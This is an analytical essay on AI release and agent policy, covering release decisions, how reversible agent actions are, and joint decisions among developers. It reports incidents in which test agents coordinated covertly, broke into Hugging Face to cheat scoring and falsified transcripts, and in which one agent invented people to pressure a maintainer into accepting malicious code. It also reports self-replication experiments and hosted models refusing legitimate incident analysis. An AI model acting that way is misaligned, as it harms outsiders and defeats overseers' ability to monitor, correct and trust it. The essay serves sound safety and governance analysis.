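Independent discovery is the hardest route to slow down. Once researchers elsewhere know that something is possible, the original developer has no influence over their work, and improving its own security makes no difference. Distillation requires access to the model's answers, so a developer can prevent it by keeping the model internal and can hinder it by watching for suspicious accounts. Employees who change companies remember which experiments worked and which failed, and this knowledge is often more useful for copying a technique than for copying a model. Stealing the weights is the quickest route, but secret thefts don't appear in the public record, so the lags in the table exclude them.

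Test scores alone cannot show how a rival replicated a capability, though uneven scores may give a clue. The Decoder suggested that K3's weak cyber results fitted the allegation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. A hosted model that refuses dangerous requests gives a distiller few examples of dangerous work to copy. But Moonshot may instead have put more effort into website programming.

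Commey offers a simple way to combine the routes. Suppose they are independent and each has a constant chance per year of succeeding, called its rate. The rates then add up, and the average wait until one succeeds is one divided by their total. With invented rates of 0.45 for independent discovery, 0.25 for distillation, 0.15 for hiring and 0.10 for theft, the total is 0.95 and the average wait is about 12.6 months. Halving the risk of theft would add only about three weeks, while stopping distillation entirely would add four and a half months.

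Most of the measured lags compare open models with hosted ones whose answers anybody could buy. A model kept wholly internal might stay ahead for longer, because nobody outside the developer could distill it. Mythos Preview offers a partial check, since few people could use it. Z.AI took five months to produce something comparable, which is no longer than the usual lag, but it could have learned from other hosted models in the meantime.

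### Whom the delay affects

A delay is useful if it holds back attackers more than defenders. In a model first published in July 2026, Commey works out when this happens. Commey distinguishes sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, from opportunistic ones, who use whatever is easy to download. The defenders are the many people who maintain software and protect networks.

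While a developer withholds its model, sophisticated attackers and defenders both look for a substitute that gives them the same relevant ability. Attackers find one at rate λ_S and defenders at rate λ_D. The probability that a group has found one by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). In Commey's baseline, λ_S is 0.95 a year and λ_D is 0.70, so attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43.

Commey then adds up the time that each group has the ability, counting later years for less by means of a discount rate ρ. The total is

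A = λ/[ρ(λ + ρ)].

Since A always rises with λ, restriction gives attackers an advantage in access exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. This could easily happen, because a spy agency can steal weights or buy accounts through intermediaries, while a volunteer who maintains free software has to wait for somebody to publish a model. Commey gives an example from July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Staff asked hosted commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the material looked like hacking, so the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

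Even if restriction gives attackers an advantage, that is not a sufficient reason to publish. At time t, publication adds q × e^(−λt) to what a group could do under restriction, where q is the model's usefulness to that group. If the model is equally useful to everyone, publication adds 0.50q to defenders after one year at the baseline rates, and 0.39q to sophisticated attackers. But opportunistic attackers gain nearly all of q, because they would have found almost no substitute under restriction. Publication also helps attackers more than defenders when defenders find substitutes faster. With a rate of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, it adds 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders after one year.

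In a simplified version of the model, where harm is proportional to the attackers' ability, there can be a threshold above which publishing is better than keeping control:

λ_S* = ρθ/(1 − θ).

Here θ is the net loss from publishing if attackers could never find a substitute, divided by the harm that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the ability from the start. If θ is 0.6 and ρ is 0.35, as in Commey's baseline, the threshold is 0.525, so publishing is better when attackers would need less than 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.8, that cutoff falls to about 8.6 months. If θ is 1 or more, the developer should keep control however quickly attackers find substitutes, because opportunistic misuse and other lasting damage outweigh the benefits of publishing. If θ is zero or less, publishing is always better.

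A fuller version compares four policies. Commey ran it with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs and recorded which policy did best in each.

| Policy | Share of settings in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

The 44% is a share of settings that Commey chose for illustration instead of estimating from data, so it is not the probability that developers should publish. When Commey narrowed the ranges of the inputs, the share for controlled access fell to 7.7%. When the ranges were wider, it rose to 32.3%, almost level with the 33.4% for open weights with safeguards. Someone who favours either policy could get a favourable percentage by choosing suitable ranges.

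How the results change with the inputs is more informative than the overall shares. Controlled access did best in 2.5% of settings in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Its share fell from 25.3% in the quarter where attackers found substitutes most slowly to 12.9% in the quarter where they found them fastest. So the amount of opportunistic misuse affected the choice more than the speed of sophisticated attackers, which dominates many arguments about release. Nobody has measured either quantity well. The harm a catastrophe would cause is also an input, so the model cannot show how much weight a developer should give to a small chance of a very large disaster.

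### Head starts for defenders

Giving a model to defenders before everyone else is a compromise between withholding and publishing. It works only if defenders finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the general release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ and have the model to themselves for a period τ, Commey gives the probability of success as

P = μ/(μ + λ_S) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)].

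In one example with a one-year head start, defenders need two years on average to deploy their protection (μ = 0.5), and attackers need three months to find a substitute (λ_S = 4). The probability of success, P, is 0.11. Even an unlimited head start would barely help, since P cannot exceed 1/9 at these rates. If defenders worked twice as fast, P would rise to about 0.20. With Commey's baseline rates, where defenders need less than five months on average and attackers about a year, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time.

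These numbers are again illustrative, but they show what a developer should measure. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Those discoveries protect nobody until programmers have fixed the flaws and users have installed the fixes. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a public-private clearinghouse that is supposed to pass such findings to defenders, but Commey notes that the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone repairs the flaws.

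Security fixes can even help attackers for a while. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's programmers had published the fixes in its code but had not yet sent them to users. A head start therefore has to last until people have installed the fixes, and defenders with an equally good model may have to change how they publish fixes.

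### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Developers that want to publish often argue that withholding a model or technique is pointless because somebody else will soon release an equivalent. This argument is sound if an adequate substitute is already public. In a case Commey considers, a hostile state already has such a substitute. Withholding another model then leaves the state's ability unchanged and may deprive defenders of a useful tool, so only preventing other misuse or lasting damage could justify it.

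Others can check a claim that a rival already has an equivalent, but a claim that a rival will have one is a forecast, often made by someone with something to gain. A company may publish its weights to undercut a competitor's product, and Commey points out that it may equally withhold them to protect its subscriptions while citing safety. These forecasts also tend to omit the date. Even if a rival is certain to release an equivalent in five months, withholding still gains five months, and those who tested Mythos used such an interval to find thousands of flaws.

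As in the two-period example with a rival, a developer that expects others to publish has a reason to publish too. How quickly attackers find substitutes depends largely on other developers' releases, so this reasoning can lead every developer to publish.

Suppose five developers have equivalent models, and each one's readiness to publish adds 0.3 to λ_S. Attackers' own research and theft add another 0.2. A developer considering whether to withhold its model faces a rate of 0.2 + 4 × 0.3, or 1.4, from everything it cannot control. This is far above Commey's threshold, which was 0.525 in the earlier example, so the developer should publish. The same reasoning is correct for each of the five, so they all publish. But if they had agreed to withhold, λ_S would have been only 0.2, well below the threshold, and keeping control would have been better.

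The example favours agreement too much in one respect, because it holds the defenders' rate fixed. Defenders also get substitutes from other developers' releases, so they too wait longer if everyone withholds. That makes control less attractive and lowers the threshold. A group that agreed to withhold a model would therefore need to give defenders access by some other means, or it might do more harm than good.

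An agreement also has to include enough of the developers that could publish. In the example, if one of the five refuses to join, λ_S is 0.5 and withholding is still barely worthwhile for the other four. If two refuse, λ_S is 0.8 and the remaining three would do better to publish. Getting enough developers to join is difficult in 2026 because the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies and most of the best closed ones come from American companies. An agreement among American developers alone could delay the first appearance of a dangerous ability, but after that it would protect the public only until Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek caught up.

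## Autonomous agents with access to outside systems

A developer that lets an AI agent act on other people's computers can cause irreversible effects, even if it gives no one a model or a technique. An agent is a model connected to software tools that let it carry out a task over many steps. Depending on its tools, it might search a company's files, run programs, send email or spend money. The developer can switch off a hosted agent within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but this does not undo the emails already sent or return the money already spent.

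### Why permissions matter more than release

Suppose a company connects a hosted model to its email. If the agent may only read messages and draft replies, an employee can delete a bad draft. If it may also send replies, it can disclose confidential information to a customer, and the company can't undo that. The model and its release terms are the same in both cases. *Revisable by Design* similarly treats reversibility as a property of a task that depends on the agent's tools and that people can know before the agent starts.

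Granting an agent a permission is the decisive step, even though the company can cancel it in seconds, because it may be the last decision a person makes before the agent acts. For example, the agent might send a thousand messages before anyone reads one.

An agent can sometimes reach systems that nobody meant it to reach. Anthropic confirmed four incidents in cybersecurity tests where Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had reported three such incidents in July, and Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in each.

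A capable agent may also turn a small permission into a larger one by finding passwords or flaws in software. The choice of model therefore still matters, since a permission that is safe to give a weak model may not be safe to give a strong one. If the weights are public, the developer cannot control what permissions other people give the model.

### Which acts somebody can undo

Waghmare and Sufi count an act as exactly reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the actor can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. These conditions give roughly the following results for common agent acts.

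| Act | Can somebody undo it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | There is nothing to restore | Private information that the agent could pass on |
| Drafting | Yes | Nothing, if no outsider has seen the draft |
| Editing with a backup | Usually | Damage to other people's later edits |
| Sending | No | Whatever the recipient learned or did |
| Paying | Sometimes, with the recipient's or bank's help | Fees, or the whole loss |
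| Deleting | Only with a backup | The loss of anything newer than the backup |
| Intruding into a system | Only in part | Stolen data and perhaps hidden ways back in |
| Setting up copies elsewhere | Only by finding every copy | Any missed copy, which may make more |

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use. They found that 62% only read information, and they put 115 of the other 203 in the most severe class. These draft ratings don't measure how often agents use each tool, but they suggest that an agent with a wide choice of tools will usually have some whose effects nobody can undo.

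Backups become less useful as other people keep working, because restoring one can erase their later changes. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on text files, a program that merged the versions kept the later work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but it could not resolve overlapping edits.

Two acts can also be more dangerous together than separately. Reading a private file changes nothing, but an agent that has read one can disclose its contents the next time it contacts an outside website. Waghmare and Sufi therefore tested a rule that requires approval for any outgoing connection after an agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recordings of earlier runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful act. The rule would have required approval before all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether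 a tool reads or writes.

### Building in an undo

Database engineers have long used transactions, which group steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. A long task that involves several companies' services can rarely work this way. A design from 1987 called a saga instead pairs each step with a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking. *POLAR* describes two systems that apply these ideas to AI agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS divides the work into short transactions and has a separate "undo agent" that records all actions so that it can reverse them.

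Other systems restore a saved state, known as a checkpoint. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent's working context and its environment to an earlier point, but keeps a memory of the failed attempt so the agent can try something else. GoEx, an experimental system from the University of California, Berkeley, lets people check an agent's action after it happens, then undo it or limit the damage.

*NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services offer an "undo" for each command where they can, and report any deadline for using it. If one service relies on others, the earliest deadline applies to the whole action. For example, if an agent books a flight with a 24-hour cancellation window and a hotel with a 48-hour one, the customer can cancel the whole trip only within the first 24 hours. *NaSh* also notes that a cloud service might undo an action without refunding the payment.

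A delay before execution can keep a risky action reversible for a while. An email held in an outbox for ten minutes can still be cancelled, but the delay helps only if somebody checks the email in that time. Human checks are hard to sustain on a large scale. In Waghmare and Sufi's recordings, their rule would have required approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 times per run. A company with a million such runs a day would get about 1.6 million requests, and reviewing them at ten seconds each would take about 4,400 hours of work a day. Its staff would probably start approving requests without reading them.

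Spending limits cap the loss but do not undo anything. They have to cover all of a company's agents together, because a limit of $100 per agent would still let 1,200 agents spend $120,000.

Most of this engineering works only within systems that the agent's operator controls. *ChronoMem* (2026) can restore an agent's entire long-term memory to an earlier version, but does not try to undo effects on other companies' services. A survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), found that only 27 of 435 works on such agents offered any form of rollback, and that methods for undoing outside effects such as payments were rarer still. More services could add an undo button, but it would not make people forget a message they had already read. The only reliable protection against such irreversible acts is to stop them beforehand. POLAR rejects any command that it cannot find a good enough way to reverse. An agent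 that could never send messages or make payments would be much safer, but many customers would have little use for it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face's staff analysed with an open-weight model. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

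METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up work. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, since many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Some joined even after noting in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

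The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

The two companies reversed much of the damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created on its own systems and began rebuilding the compromised computer cluster. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the responsible family of models and locked away their weights, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI needed more than a week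 to find every running version of a model it had never released.

New credentials made the stolen ones useless, but the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories, and nobody could make their contents secret again. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Deleting that dataset would not remove any copies already downloaded.

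An earlier clean-up had failed within days. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had regained internet access and begun rebuilding their message board. The leaders of the response had not known that the board existed or realised how important the agents' communication was, so they repaired only the damage they knew about before restarting the testing that had caused it.

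Logs help investigators work out what to undo. Hugging Face, for example, reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. But METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsifications were small, so they probably did not hide much. Even so, a recovery plan that relies on an agent's own record of its actions is unsafe if the agent can alter that record.

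### A test that reached real people

Later that month, AISI tested how well agents could attack simulated computer networks. It gave them internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

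In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The model also sent messages and files to other people, and left public instructions that later agents found and used.

AISI stopped every run within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. It then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI found no lasting harm, although the people Mythos 5 had tried to deceive had already read its messages. If the maintainer had accepted the code, other people might have installed it before anyone noticed. Publishing a corrected version would not have recovered data from computers the code had already compromised. AISI acknowledged that in several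 cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result.

Clearer instructions alone may not be enough to prevent this behaviour. Nobody had explicitly told the agents not to deceive outsiders, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe that their task had no permitted solution. But AISI found the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. In September 2026 AISI also reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Restricting access is safer because it does not depend on the agent following instructions, and AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access instead of allowing it by default.

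Both incidents happened in tests without the usual safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the test by more than a factor of 100. That is a large improvement, but companies run very large numbers of agents. The same reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and a few agents were enough to start the message board that drew in the others.

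### Copies outside the developer's reach

OpenAI and AISI could stop their agents because the models ran on computers that the two organizations or their suppliers controlled. If an agent set up working copies of itself elsewhere, closing the original endpoint would not affect those copies.

In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether models have the skills to replicate themselves. AISI says an agent would have to obtain its own weights, install them on new computers, acquire money or computing power, and keep its access while avoiding human control. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task. In the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that the five best models were strongest at obtaining money and computing power and weakest at copying themselves and keeping access. RepliBench tests these skills separately,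 and AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested most of the process from beginning to end by instructing agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working model there. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

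| Model doing the work | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 2026 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself. In a separate trial, it spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, with each new copy attacking the next machine.

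These results are better evidence of the agent's ability to copy itself than of its ability to break into servers. Each server had one easy flaw and no other defences, and the agent knew its address. The servers also had the expensive processors the model needed, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable targets would probably be the main obstacle in practice. O'Reilly, an outside security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, was not greatly impressed, because malicious software has copied itself between computers for decades. Air and colleagues note that AISI had not seen any model spontaneously try to replicate itself in its evaluations.

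An agent might be able to run a copy of itself on rented hardware without breaking into any system. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single processor that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, so about $1,500 would keep a copy running for a month. RepliBench suggests that obtaining money is one of the easier steps in self-replication.

Once copies can make more copies, people have to shut them down faster than they multiply. If a copy makes k attempts before somebody stops it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, it leaves kp successors on average, so the population dies out if kp is below 1. If each attempt takes an hour, the upper end of the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues report, their success rate of 33% means people would have to stop each copy within about three hours. Real targets are much harder, but even a success rate of 1% would give people only about four days. Companies took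 a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report that Air and colleagues cite.

A developer might not be able to end such an outbreak even by recalling its own model completely. An agent running on a hosted model could install an open-weight one, as Opus 4.6 did, and the second model would keep running after the developer switched off the first. The largest models could run undetected in fewer places. Kimi K3, for example, needs dozens of specialised processors, and their owner would probably notice someone else using them.

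Despite this progress, autonomous replication plays a smaller part in developers' safety rules than it used to. Air and colleagues point out that Anthropic has dropped it from the abilities that require its "ASL-3" safeguards, and that under OpenAI's framework it no longer determines whether a model may be released.

### Agents inside the laboratory

An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, so a safety review tied to public launch would not have covered it.

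METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded in a later summary, its *Progress Report* (2026), that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. This is a cautious finding about what could happen, but METR based it on unusual access to the companies' best internal models and to confidential information about their use.

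Internal agents can have fewer safeguards than public products. OpenAI was using automated monitors to read the reasoning of many of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

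Developers cannot cut internal agents off from everything, because a test without realistic tools may underestimate what a model could do for an attacker, and research agents need software and data. But connecting an agent to outside systems exposes other people to the agent's mistakes, whether it is a public product or an experiment. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test, and its staff had to rebuild their systems afterwards.

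## When an irreversible action calls for a joint decision

Hugging Face's staff had to clean up after a test in which they had no say, but frontier developers could not sensibly vote on every test or release that might affect someone else. Restricting votes to irreversible acts would still leave too many. People upload the weights of small models every day, and although nobody can recall them, most do no harm. The Rio Declaration of 1992, which Sunstein quotes, calls for precautions against "serious or irreversible damage". A rule for joint decisions needs to require that the damage be both serious and irreversible, along with several further conditions.

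The accord that six AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is a much looser commitment. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, all of which a company can arrange by itself.

### Six premises

A developer should not take an act alone if all of the following are true:

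1. Nobody can undo the act before serious harm occurs.
2. The possible loss is very large.
3. Most of the loss would fall on people outside the company.
4. One developer is enough to cause it.
5. Well-informed developers disagree about whether the act is wise.
6. Waiting is likely to teach them something relevant.

Together, these premises describe a mistake that one company could easily make, that would harm other people, and that nobody could correct afterwards. Each is open to a serious objection.

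A reversible act can also be catastrophic, and the premise covers such an act when the harm would come before the remedy. If a hosted model helped someone start an epidemic, the developer could switch the model off the next day, but that wouldn't undo the harm. The premise leaves out acts whose harm builds up slowly enough for the developer to notice and withdraw in time, and a vote on those would mostly add delay.

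The size of the possible loss is harder to pin down. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe that begins with a new model, so a rule about possible losses could cover everything. Developers should therefore require a specific explanation of how the act would lead to the loss, one that tests can support or undermine. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of a model with expert-level knowledge of viruses, whose public release could let unskilled people make catastrophic biological weapons. Developers can test for that ability, but they may still miss some of the danger because people can improve a model after release well beyond what the safety tests found. This justifies a margin of safety, but not treating every release as a potential disaster.

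Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) argues that people also make the opposite mistake of failing to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. A one in a thousand chance of killing ten million people amounts to ten thousand deaths on average, but people can easily treat that chance as zero.

Economists would usually deal with harm to outsiders by making the company pay for it, without requiring rivals to decide jointly. In Commey's model, a private laboratory weighs its profit against only a share, χ, of the harm it causes. Strict legal liability would push χ towards 1, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. If it had assets of $500 billion and caused a disaster costing $5 trillion, χ could not exceed 0.1. Even a developer that counted all the harm would make honest errors, which are enough to produce the unilateralist's curse.

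A more troubling objection is that a vote among developers gives outsiders no say. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which only three actors can take a step and two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect are opposed. They suggest that the vote might have to include everyone affected, but leave the question open. A joint decision among developers can reduce mistakes, but it doesn't mean the public has consented, so governments would still need the power to block an action that every developer supported.

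If one developer can cause the loss alone, one developer that refuses to join an agreement can defeat it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown in frontier model development. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never agree to one. He may well be right about a general slowdown, but an agreement about a handful of acts would require much less, and it needs to include only the developers that could take those acts soon. A joint decision is unnecessary if somebody outside the group already offers an adequate substitute.

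Developers may also disagree because their interests differ, and a vote would then mostly reflect their business models. Özcan and colleagues describe Alibaba and DeepSeek as mainly pursuing open weights and Meta as having long favoured them on ideological grounds, and they add that strategic motives can also play a part. Companies that sell hosted access have an obvious interest in voting against releasing open weights. Requiring each developer to estimate how likely a particular harm is and give its evidence would help, because others can challenge an estimate more easily than a preference.

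All the developers could also agree and be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to take a step may be skewed because it leaves out people who thought the step was a bad idea and stopped working towards it. This probably applies to frontier AI, since people who consider it too dangerous to build are unlikely to run a company that builds it. Agreement among developers is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, so the group making the decision should include some well-informed people who do not build frontier models.

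Waiting lets developers learn from one another as well as from further tests. The premise about waiting therefore still matters, even though a group vote could be better than leaving the choice to the most optimistic developer if nobody learned anything new. Suppose that five developers' estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. If they pool their evidence and act on the average estimate, the standard deviation falls to 1/√5, or about 0.45. Their chance of approving a harmful act with a true value of −1 is then 1.3%, compared with a 58% chance that at least one goes ahead if each may act alone. Comparing evidence might take only a week. If no useful test remains after that, they should vote immediately.

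### The cost of including too much

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when one member of a group can stop something that needs everybody's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling". One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In the Council's early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the United Nations.

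Suppose that any of five developers can block an act whose true value is +1, and that their errors are again independent, with a standard deviation of 1. A developer wrongly objects if its error is below −1, which happens about 16% of the time. The act goes ahead only if all five approve, so the probability that at least one blocks it is

P = 1 − 0.84⁵,

or about 58%. This equals the chance that at least one of five developers takes a harmful act of value −1 when each is free to do so. Bostrom and colleagues describe the two problems as formally equivalent, with the sign reversed.

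| Rule for five developers | Chance that a good act (+1) goes ahead | Chance that a harmful act (−1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 99.99% | 58% |
| Majority vote | 97% | 3% |
| All must approve | 42% | 0.01% |

A majority vote looks excellent in this table, but the table leaves out the cost of holding one. Let b be the share of proposed acts that are harmful, and suppose that each vote costs 0.1 in delay and effort. Compared with letting any developer act, a majority vote gains 0.547 on each harmful act and loses 0.031 on each good one. It is worth holding only if

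0.547b − 0.031(1 − b) > 0.1,

which requires b to be above about 23%. If every developer has a veto, b has to be above about 59%. A group that requires unanimity should therefore vote only on kinds of act that are more often harmful than not.

If the developer can recall a harmful act quickly enough to limit the loss to 0.1, a vote cannot prevent more loss than it causes, even if every proposed act is harmful. This is the main reason not to require joint decisions on ordinary updates to hosted models.

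Like the figures for the original curse, these percentages hold only if the developers' errors are independent. If all five made the same error, a veto would block a good act only 16% of the time. The values of +1 and −1 also make benefit and harm equal in size. When the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit, a vote can be worthwhile even if few acts are harmful.

### Who can undo the act

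If other developers could undo a release, their power would work much like a veto. Suppose one developer releases a model and each of the other four can switch it off. A harmful model with a value of −1 would stay in use only if all four misjudged it, which would happen less than 0.1% of the time. But a good model with a value of +1 would stay in use only about half the time. Bostrom and colleagues add that actors who can undo one another's decisions may get into a wasteful tug-of-war.

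Usually only the developer that released a hosted model can recall it. OpenAI cannot recall Claude, for example. The company whose optimism led to the release therefore also decides whether to end it.

Governments can sometimes force a recall, as the US Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. That gives the public some protection against a stubborn developer. It also gives one outside party a veto, with the same risk of blocking something useful by mistake. Anthropic argued that this had happened in its case.

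### Ten acts compared

The table applies the six premises to ten kinds of act. The answers are for typical cases, and several have exceptions.

| Act | Joint decision? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights at the frontier | Yes | Nobody can recall them or fully know what people will do with them |
| Publishing weights behind the frontier | Usually not | An adequate substitute is often public already |
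| Giving weights to selected recipients | Only if there are many recipients or their security is weak | A leak would turn the transfer into an open release |
| General hosted release | Usually not | The developer can withdraw the model |
| Publishing a full training recipe | Only for a major advance in capability | Every developer can use it in all its later models |
| Publishing a safety method | No | It protects the public only where developers use it |
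| Launching an agent with broad outside access | Not for each launch | There are too many launches, and most possible losses are limited |
| Starting a large training run | No | The developer can stop the run and keep the model to itself |
| Using AI to develop its successor | Yes, once people no longer direct the work | Errors may pass from one generation to the next |
| Deleting weights | No | The developer bears most of the loss and can avoid it with a backup |

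Supporters of open models will object most to requiring a joint decision on releasing frontier weights, though the group could still approve a model that had no dangerous ability. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly calls for a cost-benefit analysis of each release instead of an ideological commitment to publishing, but it considers publishing any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction irresponsible. If developers carried out that analysis alone, as some would prefer, the unilateralist's curse would return.

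Models behind the frontier need a more careful test than age or rank on a general benchmark. Commey defines an adequate substitute in terms of a particular ability and period, and notes that a model might replace another for finding software flaws but not for carrying out a whole attack. An open model that ranks tenth overall could therefore be the first to give the public a dangerous ability. Its release should go to a joint decision, even though the ninth-ranked model's release might not need one.

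Gated weights fall between open and hosted release because much depends on who receives them. A developer can reasonably arrange a small, short trial on its own. But without a limit on the number of recipients, it could avoid the rule on open release by giving the weights to hundreds of companies and calling them "selected."

The developer should normally decide alone whether to release a hosted model, even if it is the best model in the world, because competition between hosted models brings users large benefits and recalling a model ends most of the risk. The exception is a model that could do irreparable damage with a single answer its filters failed to stop, since all six premises may then hold.

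The danger of a training recipe depends on how people use it, so it is hard for one company to judge alone. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) illustrates this with a thought experiment. Group A runs a powerful AI system that lacks one key cognitive ability. Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes too powerful for people to stop. Group B could not have foreseen this by studying its own algorithm, because the danger came from combining it with Group A's system. If the two groups had reviewed the algorithm together, they might have spotted the danger, provided that Group A was willing to describe its system.

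The same reasoning could justify reviewing nearly every algorithm, since almost any of them might be a missing piece. Joint review should therefore be limited to a few recipes that greatly increase capability and that rivals are unlikely to find soon on their own. Most safety methods should be exempt. If a method makes models safer but also much more capable, the group should treat it as a capability recipe, because readers can use it to make models more capable whatever its inventor calls it.

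Autonomous agents can do irreversible harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, but developers and their customers launch them too often for a committee to review each launch. It would be more useful for developers to agree once on minimum standards for isolation and monitoring, and then let each company decide on its own launches. But deliberately giving open internet access to an agent that could keep working copies of itself running outside its developer's control should require a joint decision.

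### Training runs and self-improving AI

A developer can stop even a large, expensive training run at any time. Afterwards it has a model file on its own computers, which it can lock away or erase. Joint decisions should apply to later steps, such as publishing the file, failing to guard it or giving the model real work, because most of the irreversible harm would come from those.

Many people who worry about AI would disagree. Writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. Their concern is reasonable, because a model can be dangerous inside the company that trained it.

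However, Lifland's own estimates suggest that how a developer uses its finished models matters more than when it starts training the next one. He calculates that Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in starting a training run, while its other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If the company always waited 14 days before using a new model for AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. Both figures come from a speculative model and are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. The comparison still supports paying more attention to how developers use AI to build its successors.

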